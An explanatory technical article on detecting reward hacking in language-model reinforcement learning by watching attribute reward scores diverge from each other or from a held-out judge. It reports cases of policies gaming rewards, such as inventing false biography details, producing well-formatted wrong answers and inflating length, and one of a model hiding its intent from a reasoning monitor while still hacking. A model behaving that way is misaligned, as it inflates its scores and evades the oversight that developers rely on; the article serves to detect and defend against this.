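# Divergence among attribute reward scores as an early warning of reward hacking

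## Attribute scores, reward hacking and the proposed warning signal

In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of building a language model, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade often combines several scores, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Sometimes the combined score rises while the answers get no better, or get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and developers often discover it only after training, when people or a stronger model read the answers. One idea that would take less work is to watch the separate scores during training. If scores that normally rise and fall together stop doing so, or if they drift away from the scores of a judge not used in training, the developer has reason to stop the run or investigate.

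### Where the scores come from

The *policy* is the language model under training. The *reference policy* is the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

One way to score a policy's answers is with a second network, a *reward model*, which learns from human judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its output layer, and attaches a *head* that turns the network's internal summary of the text into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The Bradley–Terry model links those numbers to the annotators' choices:

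P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

So a lead of two points means that annotators should prefer A about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding ten points to every answer to one prompt leaves the fit unchanged, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

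Ratings avoid that problem. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators rated each of some 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The comparison model has one output, but the *HelpSteer2* reward model has five, called *attribute heads*, each of which produces an *attribute score*. Training minimizes the squared difference between the five predictions and the five human ratings. Because the scale is absolute, one can compare a head's average score over many prompts at step 100 with its average at step 500, which is roughly what a warning signal requires.

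The five heads have separate labels but share one network, which processes the answer once and compresses it into one long vector. Each head is a different weighting of that vector's entries, so five scores take hardly more computation than one, but an error in the shared network can affect all five. The two designs can also be combined. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a comparison head and several attribute heads on the same network and trains them together by adding the two losses.

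Attribute scores can come from a learned head, a program check or a rubric. A program check might test whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the output follows a required format. In the rubric setup studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a language model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Most of the published runs that bear on the proposal use program checks or rubrics, and it is an open question how well their results carry over to learned heads, which share a network.

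### From several scores to one reward

The learning algorithm needs a single number, the *aggregate reward*. The usual choice is a weighted sum. The one in HelpSteer2 is

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

with weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark for reward models. Complexity and verbosity get no weight, though the network still produces both scores for every answer, so a developer can log them for free. Rubric rewards work much the same way: the aggregate is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies. The weights can also vary with the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 19 attribute outputs and added a small network that reads the prompt and sets the weights, so that safety can count for more when a prompt invites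 an unsafe answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that using several attributes should make a reward harder to hack, since the policy has to balance them and cannot win on helpfulness alone while neglecting verbosity. That seems right, but a plain sum offers limited protection. A point gained on an easy attribute counts as much as an equally weighted point gained on a hard one, so progress on the easy one can offset stagnation elsewhere. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) gives an example from a medical search agent, though neither score came from a learned attribute head. When the reward added a format score to a correctness score, the format score rose steadily while correctness oscillated without a clear upward trend, even though format made up only a small part of the total.

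### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes one or more answers to each.
2. The scoring system grades every answer on each attribute and combines the grades into the aggregate reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from the reference policy.
4. The algorithm updates the policy, making answers with better-than-expected results more likely and the others less likely.

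The round then repeats, for dozens to thousands of steps. Two algorithms are common in this literature for step 4. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far one update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

The policy maximizes the average of r(x, y) minus τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and τ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. The PPO run in HelpSteer2 used τ = 0.003 and lasted 64 steps, with an evaluation every four steps.

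The KL penalty is used because reward models are imperfect, and a policy that moves far from familiar answers can reach ones that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty helps, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, not in which direction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a superficial trick such as a flattering tone may barely increase the KL divergence, and that policies over-optimize their rewards even under strict KL limits. A developer who watches only the reward and the KL divergence can therefore miss the problem, which is why researchers are interested in other signals.

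### What counts as reward hacking

The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take a proxy reward, which training optimizes, and a true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

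That is, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms that its owner values equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, hacking is impossible because the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair becomes hackable because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

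Their main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. So a careful choice of attributes and weights will almost never rule hacking out. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a given training run will lead to hacking, which is what a warning signal has to indicate for each run.

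Language model researchers often use "reward hacking" a little more loosely, to mean that the optimized reward rises while the quality it stands for falls or stops improving. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, count runs in which the training reward rose while a stronger panel's reward leveled off.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a help-desk assistant with the weighted sum above. The people who rated the reward model's training data tended to mark long answers as more helpful, so the helpfulness head learned to score them higher. During training, the assistant's answers grow from 150 words to 400. The extra sentences restate the question and add advice nobody asked for, some of it wrong. Meanwhile, a *held-out judge*, an evaluator whose scores the company records but never optimizes, grades the answers' correctness on the same 0–4 scale.

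| | Before training | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Correctness score | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Coherence score | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Aggregate reward | 5.84 | 6.28 |
| Held-out judge's correctness score | 3.0 | 2.4 |

During reward hacking, a run looks healthy to anyone who checks only the aggregate reward. This premise is plausible, since Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their attribute scores correlated strongly with verbosity and had to subtract a verbosity term from each score to remove the bias.

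### The two forms of the signal

The first form is *between-attribute divergence*: attribute scores move apart from one another, relative to how they normally move together. In the invented case helpfulness gains 0.8 while correctness slips by 0.1. Whether that is alarming depends on the pair. In the human ratings of HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so a split between them is odd. Helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of only 0.06, and a split there would mean little. (Those figures describe differences among answers, and a monitor tracks averages over time, so they are a starting point rather than a threshold; the next section gives formulas.)

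The intuition is that an exploit usually raises particular attribute scores rather than all of them. For example, padding an answer with specifics can raise its detail score without improving its correctness score. This happened in a biography-writing task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), where the reward had three components. The policy learned to fill biographies with exact dates, award names and institutions, many of them false, which inflated the number of checkable claims. Its detail score rose from 0.30 before training to 0.96, while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The overall performance figure still looked high, and the hack was visible only in the imbalance among the component scores.

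Attribute scores can also diverge without reward hacking. A policy may learn a format in its first few dozen steps but need far longer to become more accurate, and some qualities, such as completeness and brevity, trade off against each other. Divergence also fails to reveal an exploit that produces a *shared error*, which moves all the scores in the same direction on the same answer.

The second form is the *score–judge gap*, the difference between an attribute score used in training and a held-out judge's score for the same attribute. In the table, the gap for correctness grows from zero to 0.5. Every update pushes the policy toward whatever raises the training score, errors included, so that score will almost inevitably rise. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls such a rise uninformative by itself for this reason.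 No update directly optimizes the held-out judge's score, but it should also rise if the answers have improved.

"Directly" matters in that argument. A judge that resembles the training scorer can fall for the same tricks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge from the same model family as the training reward registered a decline in quality, but a smaller one than a more distant judge did. And no judge is free of bias, which is why Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, decline to interpret the size of the gap and look at its trend. A judge that is always half a point too strict shifts its whole curve by half a point. It cannot make that curve fall while the training score rises. (A judge whose errors change as the policy's style changes could, and they concede this.)

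Between-attribute divergence takes almost no extra computation because the scoring system has already computed the attribute scores. Using a held-out judge means evaluating the answers again, and good judges are expensive. Yang and colleagues ran theirs only every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much per token as their training judge. Both forms of divergence differ from disagreement within a *reward ensemble*, a set of reward models that all predict the same quantity. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies these ensembles, and a later section compares them with attribute scores.

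### Stopping, investigating or penalizing

A developer can do quite different things with such a signal, and evidence for one use does not automatically support another.

The bluntest response to a warning is to stop the run and keep an earlier checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal closely related to the score–judge gap. Its rule ends a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. It caught 99 percent of the hacking runs and stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. However, the runs were simulated, and the simulator gave every hacking run a curve that peaks and then declines, which is the pattern the rule looks for. Stopping can also sacrifice reward. In small environments without language models, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a cautious stopping rule always prevented the harm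 but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the achievable reward on average. How well stopping works depends heavily on the *onset*, the step at which hacking begins under some stated rule, and the *lead time*, the number of steps by which the alarm precedes either the onset or the later fall in quality.

The signal can be less reliable if it is only used to prompt an investigation, because a false alarm then wastes an hour of reading rather than a training run. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook about rewards that programs compute, advises looking at the reward components first and then auditing the behavior when reward goes up and evaluation goes down. The investigation is needed because a drop on an outside measure can have more mundane causes than reward hacking. After the PPO run in HelpSteer2, which weighted correctness most heavily, the policy's score on TruthfulQA,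 a test of truthfulness, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suspected that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test.

The riskiest use is to put the signal into the reward, for example by subtracting points whenever the attribute scores diverge, because the policy is then rewarded for not triggering it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behavior. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes a case where developers made a monitor of a model's written reasoning part of the reward, and the model learned to hide its intent in that reasoning while continuing to hack. The survey extends the concern to early stopping. The pressure there is probably much weaker, since no update rewards the policy for avoiding the alarm, but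 a developer who keeps restarting with new settings until the alarm no longer triggers is also selecting for policies that avoid it. Penalizing between-attribute divergence has a further drawback. It favors exploits that raise every score together over those that raise only some, so it could steer training toward shared errors, which this signal cannot detect. This last point is inferred from the incentives, not from an observed result.

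## How to measure divergence among attribute scores

In the hypothetical help-desk run, the helpfulness score rose by 0.8 while the correctness score fell by 0.1. To judge whether that divergence is large, the developer needs to know how much each score varies from answer to answer and how closely the two normally move together. The developer therefore scores the reference policy's answers before reinforcement learning begins, then expresses later scores as changes from that baseline and combines the changes into one number per checkpoint.

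### Scores, prompts and a baseline

It makes sense to log every attribute score that the scoring system produces, including those with no weight in the aggregate reward, and to log each one before any weighting or penalty. The developer then chooses a fixed set of prompts, perhaps a few hundred, that training doesn't use. The policy answers these prompts at every checkpoint, with the same sampling settings.

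The reference policy goes first. From its scores the developer computes a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k for each attribute k, and a correlation ρ_jk for each pair of attributes j and k. At training step t the current policy's answers have an average score m_k(t), and the *standardized change* is

z_k(t) = (m_k(t) − μ_k) / σ_k

A value of +1 means the average answer now scores as high as a reference answer one standard deviation above the mean. Dividing by σ_k matters even when all attributes use the same rating scale. In the human ratings that Wang, Dong and colleagues collected for HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence. A rise of half a point is therefore 0.39 standard deviations for helpfulness but 0.77 for coherence.

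The baseline has to stay frozen, because recomputing μ_k and σ_k on every batch would make each standardized score average zero at every step and hide the drift. Two projects have used frozen statistics, though to stabilize training rather than to monitor it. In the HelpSteer2 PPO run, the researchers standardized the aggregate reward using its mean and standard deviation over the HelpSteer2 responses. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, trained a medical assistant on a mixture of learned reward models, rubric scores and format checks, and used frozen reference statistics to put them all on one scale.

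### Four divergence statistics

In a hypothetical run, the standardized changes are +0.9 for helpfulness, −0.2 for correctness, +0.1 for coherence, +1.4 for complexity and +2.0 for verbosity. The answers have become much longer and more complicated, and they score higher on helpfulness, but correctness has not improved and may have fallen slightly.

The simplest statistic counts *opposite signs of change*:

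N(t) = number of attribute pairs in which one z is above ε and the other is below −ε

The margin ε screens out noise. With 400 answers, an average has a standard error of about 0.05 standard deviations, so 0.1 is a reasonable margin. With that margin, correctness in the example moves against helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, so three of the ten pairs move in opposite directions. People already look for this pattern by eye. Verma reports a run with program-computed rewards in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, though this compares a reward with accuracy, not two attribute scores. The count misses pairs in which both scores rise but by very different amounts, such as verbosity at +2.0 and coherence at +0.1.

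The *spread of standardized changes* doesn't have that problem. It is the standard deviation of the K changes around their mean z̄:

S(t) = √[ (1/K) × Σ_k (z_k(t) − z̄(t))² ]

The five changes in the example have a mean of 0.84 and a spread of about 0.81. If all five had been +1.5, the mean would be 1.5 and the spread zero, whether the answers had improved or the policy had found an exploit that raises every score (a later section explains how that happens). S is a textbook statistic applied here to attribute scores, and doesn't come from a published reinforcement learning run.

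A *fall in correlation* uses the individual answers instead of the averages:

C_jk(t) = ρ_jk under the reference policy − ρ_jk among the current policy's answers

The correlation between attribute scores can't be calculated from the five numbers above, and it can reveal changes that averages miss. Helpfulness and correctness might both have gone up overall, for example, while the answers with the highest helpfulness scores are no longer the more correct ones. The sampling error depends heavily on the starting correlation. With 400 answers, the standard error is about 0.006 for a correlation of 0.94 and about 0.05 for one near zero, so a drop of 0.1 is clear evidence of a change in the first case but only suggestive in the second. Xu and colleagues do calculate correlations among reward signals during training, but they use them to reduce the weight of redundant signals, so using correlation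 as an alarm is again a new use of a standard statistic.

The fourth statistic, the *Mahalanobis distance*, measures how far the whole set of changes lies from the reference distribution, allowing for the usual correlations. Write z for the column of K changes and R for the reference correlation matrix:

D(t) = √( zᵀ R⁻¹ z )

The inverse of R makes a shift count for more when it goes against the usual pattern. This is easiest to see when every pair of attributes has the same correlation ρ, because the squared distance then breaks into two parts:

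D² = K z̄² / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) + K S² / (1 − ρ)

One part of D² comes from the change the scores share, and the other from the spread among their changes. The spread counts for more when the scores are usually more correlated. With ρ = 0.5, the example gives D² = 1.2 + 6.6 = 7.8, so D is about 2.8. If all five scores change by +1.5, D is about 1.9, all of it from the shared part. A joint rise therefore increases D, unlike S, but a real improvement of the same size would increase D just as much.

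The Mahalanobis distance has the best record on reinforcement learning runs, although not with attribute scores. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built InfoRM, a reward model with a narrow internal layer that is supposed to keep only the information about an answer that predicts human preferences. They recorded the mean and covariance of that layer's values for responses from before reinforcement learning. Then they trained policies with PPO and measured each new response's Mahalanobis distance from the earlier ones. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were much farther away than normal ones.

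They turned the distance into a monitor by computing a p-value for each response, using the fact that the squared distance has a chi-squared distribution if the reference values are Gaussian. A response with a p-value below, say, 0.01 counts as an outlier, and the share of outliers measures how bad the hacking is. They propose using that share for early stopping.

With five attribute scores in place of the narrow layer, the same cutoff would flag any single answer with D above 3.9. But ratings that bunch near the top of a scale aren't Gaussian, so it would be safer to set the cutoff at the distance that only 1 percent of the reference answers exceed. More seriously, Miao and colleagues didn't observe the outlier pattern in standard reward models, which attribute heads are normally built on. Their result makes it plausible that the distance would work on attribute scores, but it doesn't test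 this directly.

### How closely attributes normally move together

All of this depends on the baseline correlations, and published figures are sparse. The fullest set comes from the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and its predecessor, HelpSteer, which relied on one annotator per response:

| Attribute | HelpSteer2 mean (0–4) | HelpSteer2 standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer |
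|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

These correlations affect how unusual a given gap between two scores is. Across reference answers, the gap between two standardized scores with correlation ρ has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). In the invented example, helpfulness exceeds correctness by 1.1, and verbosity exceeds helpfulness by the same amount. With the HelpSteer2 correlations, the first gap is 3.3 standard deviations and the second is only 0.8. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this difference and the spread S does not, which is a strong reason to prefer the distance once the developer has trustworthy correlations.

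The table is still the wrong source for these correlations, because it describes people's ratings and a monitor would use the outputs of heads. Zhang and colleagues write the score of head k as r_k = w_kᵀ f, where f is the vector that the shared network produces for an answer and w_k holds the head's weights. A change in f shifts the score of every head whose weights point in roughly the direction of the change, so the outputs of two heads may well correlate more strongly than the ratings they predict. A monitor can instead compute the correlations from the head outputs on the reference policy's answers, which takes little compute.

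ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 attribute outputs that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built, shows how much this can matter. The researchers published no coefficients for its outputs' strong correlations with verbosity, but they did give the formula that removes them:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k × r_verbosity

They chose λ_k to make the rank correlation between r′_k and verbosity zero on the responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4. The correlation is zero only on those responses, and it can return in the corrected scores a developer monitors as training changes the policy's answers.

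#### Nearly duplicate heads

Some of ArmoRM's 19 outputs nearly repeat each other. It has one helpfulness output trained on HelpSteer's human ratings and another on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. HelpSteer's correctness is also much like UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The researchers kept such pairs separate because different judges had rated them under different rubrics.

A near-duplicate head adds little to a divergence monitor. If two heads have a correlation of 0.99, one score leaves only 2 percent of the variance in the other unexplained (1 − ρ²). Their weights point in almost the same direction, so an exploit that raises one score will nearly always raise the other. The duplicate also distorts the statistics. In the five-score example, with the policy unchanged, adding a copy of helpfulness lowers the spread from 0.81 to 0.74, while adding a copy of verbosity instead raises it to 0.86.

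The Mahalanobis distance avoids this double counting but exaggerates small gaps between near-duplicate scores. If two standardized scores have a correlation of 0.99, the gap between them has a standard deviation of just 0.14, so a gap of 0.3, which might come from a slight change in style, counts as more than two standard deviations. It is better to average the duplicates into one score or drop one of them before measuring divergence.

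A quick way to look for duplicate heads is to compare their weights, which needs no prompts or answers. The software in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) computes the cosine similarity between pairs of reward directions, and a developer can run it directly on ArmoRM's 19 outputs. It classifies a pair as aligned above 0.5, orthogonal between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict below −0.3. But a pair can count as aligned without being close to duplicates, and the cosine ignores how the entries of f vary together. Two heads with perpendicular weights can still produce strongly correlated scores if the features they use tend to rise and fall together, so the correlation of the actual scores is the more dependable check.

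### Weighting scores by their entropy

A noisy score will wander away from the others for no good reason, so a monitor might give unreliable scores less weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, offer a way to do this without human labels. Their setting is a reward model with one head per safety rule, such as avoiding toxic language. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, and computed the entropy of each rule's ratings:

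H_k = −Σ_v p_k(v) × log p_k(v)

Here p_k(v) is the share of responses to which rule k gives the rating v. Entropy is low when most ratings fall on a few values and highest when they are spread evenly. The researchers checked how often each rule's ratings picked the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined.

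ENCORE therefore weights each rule by

w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ), with τ = 2

This τ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61. A rule with 90 percent of its ratings at one value and 10 percent at another has an entropy of 0.33, and gets 1.9 times as much weight as the first rule. On the safety portion of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy was 88.5 percent with these weights and 85.5 percent with equal weights.

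In a monitor, the same weights could replace the 1/K in the spread:

S_w(t) = √[ Σ_k w_k × (z_k(t) − z̄_w(t))² ], where z̄_w is the weighted mean

The RewardBench result is thin support for this use, since it involved no reinforcement learning.

The finding held up in a longer version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.94 with a smaller rating model and −0.89 with twenty rules. But high entropy doesn't always mean low accuracy. A rule that spread its ratings evenly and ranked every pair correctly would have the highest possible entropy and perfect accuracy. A saturated score has low entropy, so it would get a large weight even though it has almost no room to rise. The pattern also may not hold for general qualities. In HelpSteer2, coherence has the narrowest spread of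 the five attributes, yet annotators agreed on it far less (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on helpfulness or correctness (0.79).

### A length head as a monitored score

Because longer answers are such a common exploit, a score that isolates length could be a useful thing to watch. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two heads on one network, one for quality and one for length. Three terms shape the training:

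- The sum of the two heads has to predict which response annotators preferred.
- The term |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length) pushes the length head to follow the number of tokens and the quality head to ignore it.
- A penalty on the overlap between the two heads' weights keeps them apart.

On test data, the quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length. It predicted annotators' choices 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for an ordinary reward model. The researchers then used only the quality head in reinforcement learning and discarded the length head.

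A developer could keep the length head running and log its score with almost no extra compute. Counting tokens would also show that answers are growing, but the length head converts that growth into reward. Since the two heads sum to a prediction of preference, a rise in the length score estimates how much the extra length would have added to the reward from a model that favored long answers as much as the annotators did. If the length score climbs while training optimizes only the quality score, the quality head is probably still rewarding length. This is a realistic worry because, when annotators had preferred the shorter response, the quality head also scored it higher only 45.4 percent of the time, which is better than the ordinary model's 39.3 percent but still below chance. Chen and colleagues also point out that the covariance between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement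 learning, so a head that ignores length at the start may not continue to ignore it.

### Divergence without hacking

Some divergences are real trade-offs. Suppose a policy learns to answer more briefly, and its brevity score changes by +1.2 while its completeness score changes by −0.8 (invented numbers). The gap is 2.0, but users may well prefer the new answers. The correlation between the two scores under the reference policy helps show whether the gap is unusual. If the correlation was −0.6, the gap is only 1.1 times the standard deviation of the difference between the scores. If it was +0.6, the gap is 2.2 times that standard deviation. Even a familiar trade-off may not be a good one, so somebody has to read the answers to judge whether they are better.

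A change in the prompt mix can make attribute scores diverge even when the policy hasn't changed. For example, correctness might average 3.4 on easy prompts and 2.4 on hard ones, while verbosity averages 1.8 and 2.6. If the share of hard prompts rises from 50 to 70 percent, average correctness falls from 2.9 to 2.7 and average verbosity rises from 2.2 to 2.36. This is the main reason to use a fixed prompt set, especially in runs that move to harder prompts as the policy improves.

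Saturated scores can increase spread and lower correlations even when a policy is improving. With HelpSteer2's ratings, coherence can rise by at most 0.56 standard deviations before it reaches the maximum of 4, while verbosity can rise by 2.6. The uniform rise of +1.5 in the earlier example would therefore be impossible on that scale, and a policy that improves in every respect will show some spread. Coherence's correlation with helpfulness also fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2. The researchers attribute this to stronger models being nearly always coherent, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. A policy that gets better during training could cause the same drop. A saturated score is still worth logging because it can go down.

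Incompatible scales are mostly a solved problem. ArmoRM's training data mixed ratings from 0 to 4, ratings from 1 to 10 and true-or-false labels, and the researchers mapped them all onto the range from 0 to 1. Scores with equal ranges can still have different spreads, but dividing by σ_k corrects for that. The exception is a head trained on comparisons, whose scores can include an arbitrary offset for each prompt. These offsets cancel out of the average change as long as the prompts stay the same, but they inflate σ_k if the developer computes it over answers to different prompts, which makes every standardized change look too small. For such a head, the developer should compute σ_k from the variation among answers to the same prompt.

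### Batch averages and per-prompt changes

Measuring divergence on the training batches takes the least computation, because the system has already scored them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a deliberately biased reward and an unbiased one. At each step it averages the difference between the two over all sampled outputs, then smooths the curve before applying a threshold. Batch averages are noisy because each batch contains different prompts. The difference between the averages of two independent batches of 256 answers has a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations. If 70 percent of the variance comes from the prompts, using the same prompts both times reduces the standard error to about 0.05.

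Averages can also hide a hack that affects few prompts. If correctness falls by 2 standard deviations on one prompt in ten and rises by 0.1 on the rest, the average drops by only 0.11. To catch this, the developer can compute a change for each prompt x:

d_k(x, t) = (average score of the current answers to x − average score of the reference answers to x) / σ_k

A natural measure is the share of prompts on which two attribute scores move in opposite directions. This share won't start at zero because of random variation. If the two scores have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, random variation alone moves them in opposite directions with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which is 11 percent at a correlation of 0.94 and 48 percent at 0.06. The right baseline is the same share measured between two separate sets of answers from the reference policy. Scoring several answers per prompt reduces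 the noise, and GRPO already samples a group of answers for each training prompt.

Per-prompt data also makes it possible to measure correlation within prompts, which is more informative than correlation across a whole batch. Hard prompts tend to lower both helpfulness and correctness, so the batch correlation can stay high even when the two scores no longer correlate among answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares answers only within each prompt's group, so the within-prompt correlation is closer to what training acts on. A sensible compromise is to log batch averages at every step and run the fixed prompts at each checkpoint, which would have been every four steps in the HelpSteer2 PPO run.

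## Training runs in which the attribute scores moved apart

Practitioners already recommend logging the components of a reward separately, but mostly to find out what went wrong. Verma's handbook, for instance, recommends checking the logged components after accuracy falls, to see which one the policy is exploiting. For early warning, Verma relies on other measurements, such as the policy's entropy (how varied its word choices are), the spread of rewards within a group and the KL divergence. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes training-time monitors that include the KL divergence, an index of outliers in a reward model's internal layer, and stress tests that alter the policy's answers to see whether the reward model responds to irrelevant features. None of these compares one attribute score with another.

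A limited search turned up no published test of whether divergence among the scores of learned attribute heads can serve as a warning of reward hacking. In several runs, however, the components of a reward visibly moved apart. Nearly all of these runs use program checks or automatic evaluators.

### A rising total with falling accuracy

The clearest numbers come from Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 10,000 math problems with GRPO. Three program checks scored each answer from 0 to 1:

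- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the known one.
- Format is 1 if the output consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block.
- Length is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and then declines to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

Each score had a weight of 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the aggregate reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the combined format and length score rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, a gain about four times as large as the loss in accuracy. The answers also became much shorter, which makes sense because a short guess in the right format gets two points even if it is wrong, whereas a long attempt that reaches the 3,000-token limit gets nothing for format or length and probably never reaches an answer.

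Yuan and colleagues call an answer's list of scores its *reward profile*. The scores are for accuracy, format and length, in that order, so [1, 0, 1] is a correct answer in the wrong format and [0, 1, 1] is a wrong answer in the right format. Both profiles add up to 2. GRPO compares only the totals within a group, so if a group of eight contains four answers of each kind, every total equals the group's average and the update doesn't favor the correct answers.

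The problem then reinforces itself, because as wrong but well-formatted answers become more common, fewer groups contain a correct answer to learn from. If all problems were equally hard, an accuracy of 0.258 would leave about 9 percent of eight-answer groups without a correct answer, and an accuracy of 0.090 would leave 47 percent. Yuan and colleagues call this process *reward-profile collapse* and stress that it doesn't require a faulty score. Each of the three checks measures something the developer wants, and the collapse comes from adding their scores together.

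A similar pattern appeared in question answering with citations, where automatic evaluators scored correctness and citation quality. On one set of questions that call for long explanations, training Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights raised its citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 (out of 100) while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example from the citation experiments, the model cited the passage containing the answer, a person's name, but then described a government department without giving the name. Both scores rose on a second set of questions.

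### Why training favors the easier score

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that in a simple model this is the expected outcome. The model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Both are either 0 or 1, and the policy chooses among three behaviors:

- The failing behavior earns neither reward.
- The easy behavior always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward too.
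- The hard behavior earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

A rule f for combining the rewards is *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards leaves the result unchanged, as in a plain sum. Under any such rule, the easy behavior's expected reward exceeds the hard behavior's by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)]

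This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1 and the rule assigns a higher value to one reward than to none. By the theorem, the probability of the easy behavior then goes to 1 from any starting point, provided that each GRPO update equals its average value and the rule never assigns a lower value for earning more. The proof compares the two behaviors case by case. They tie when both rewards are earned together. In the remaining cases, the easy behavior earns a point every time and the hard one only sometimes. An answer's GRPO advantage can only go up with its own reward, so the easy behavior has the higher average advantage under any policy.

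With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard behavior is correct 91 percent of the time and the easy one 10 percent. Yet the easy behavior averages 1 + 0.1 = 1.10 points and the hard one 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01. If the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the true reward is 0.83 for the hard behavior and 0.19 for the easy one. Training would therefore reduce the true reward by more than three-quarters while raising the summed score by 0.09 points. This might take a long time, since the theorem describes only the eventual outcome. Starting from 45 percent hard and 5 percent easy behavior, the shift took about 10,000 updates in the calculation.

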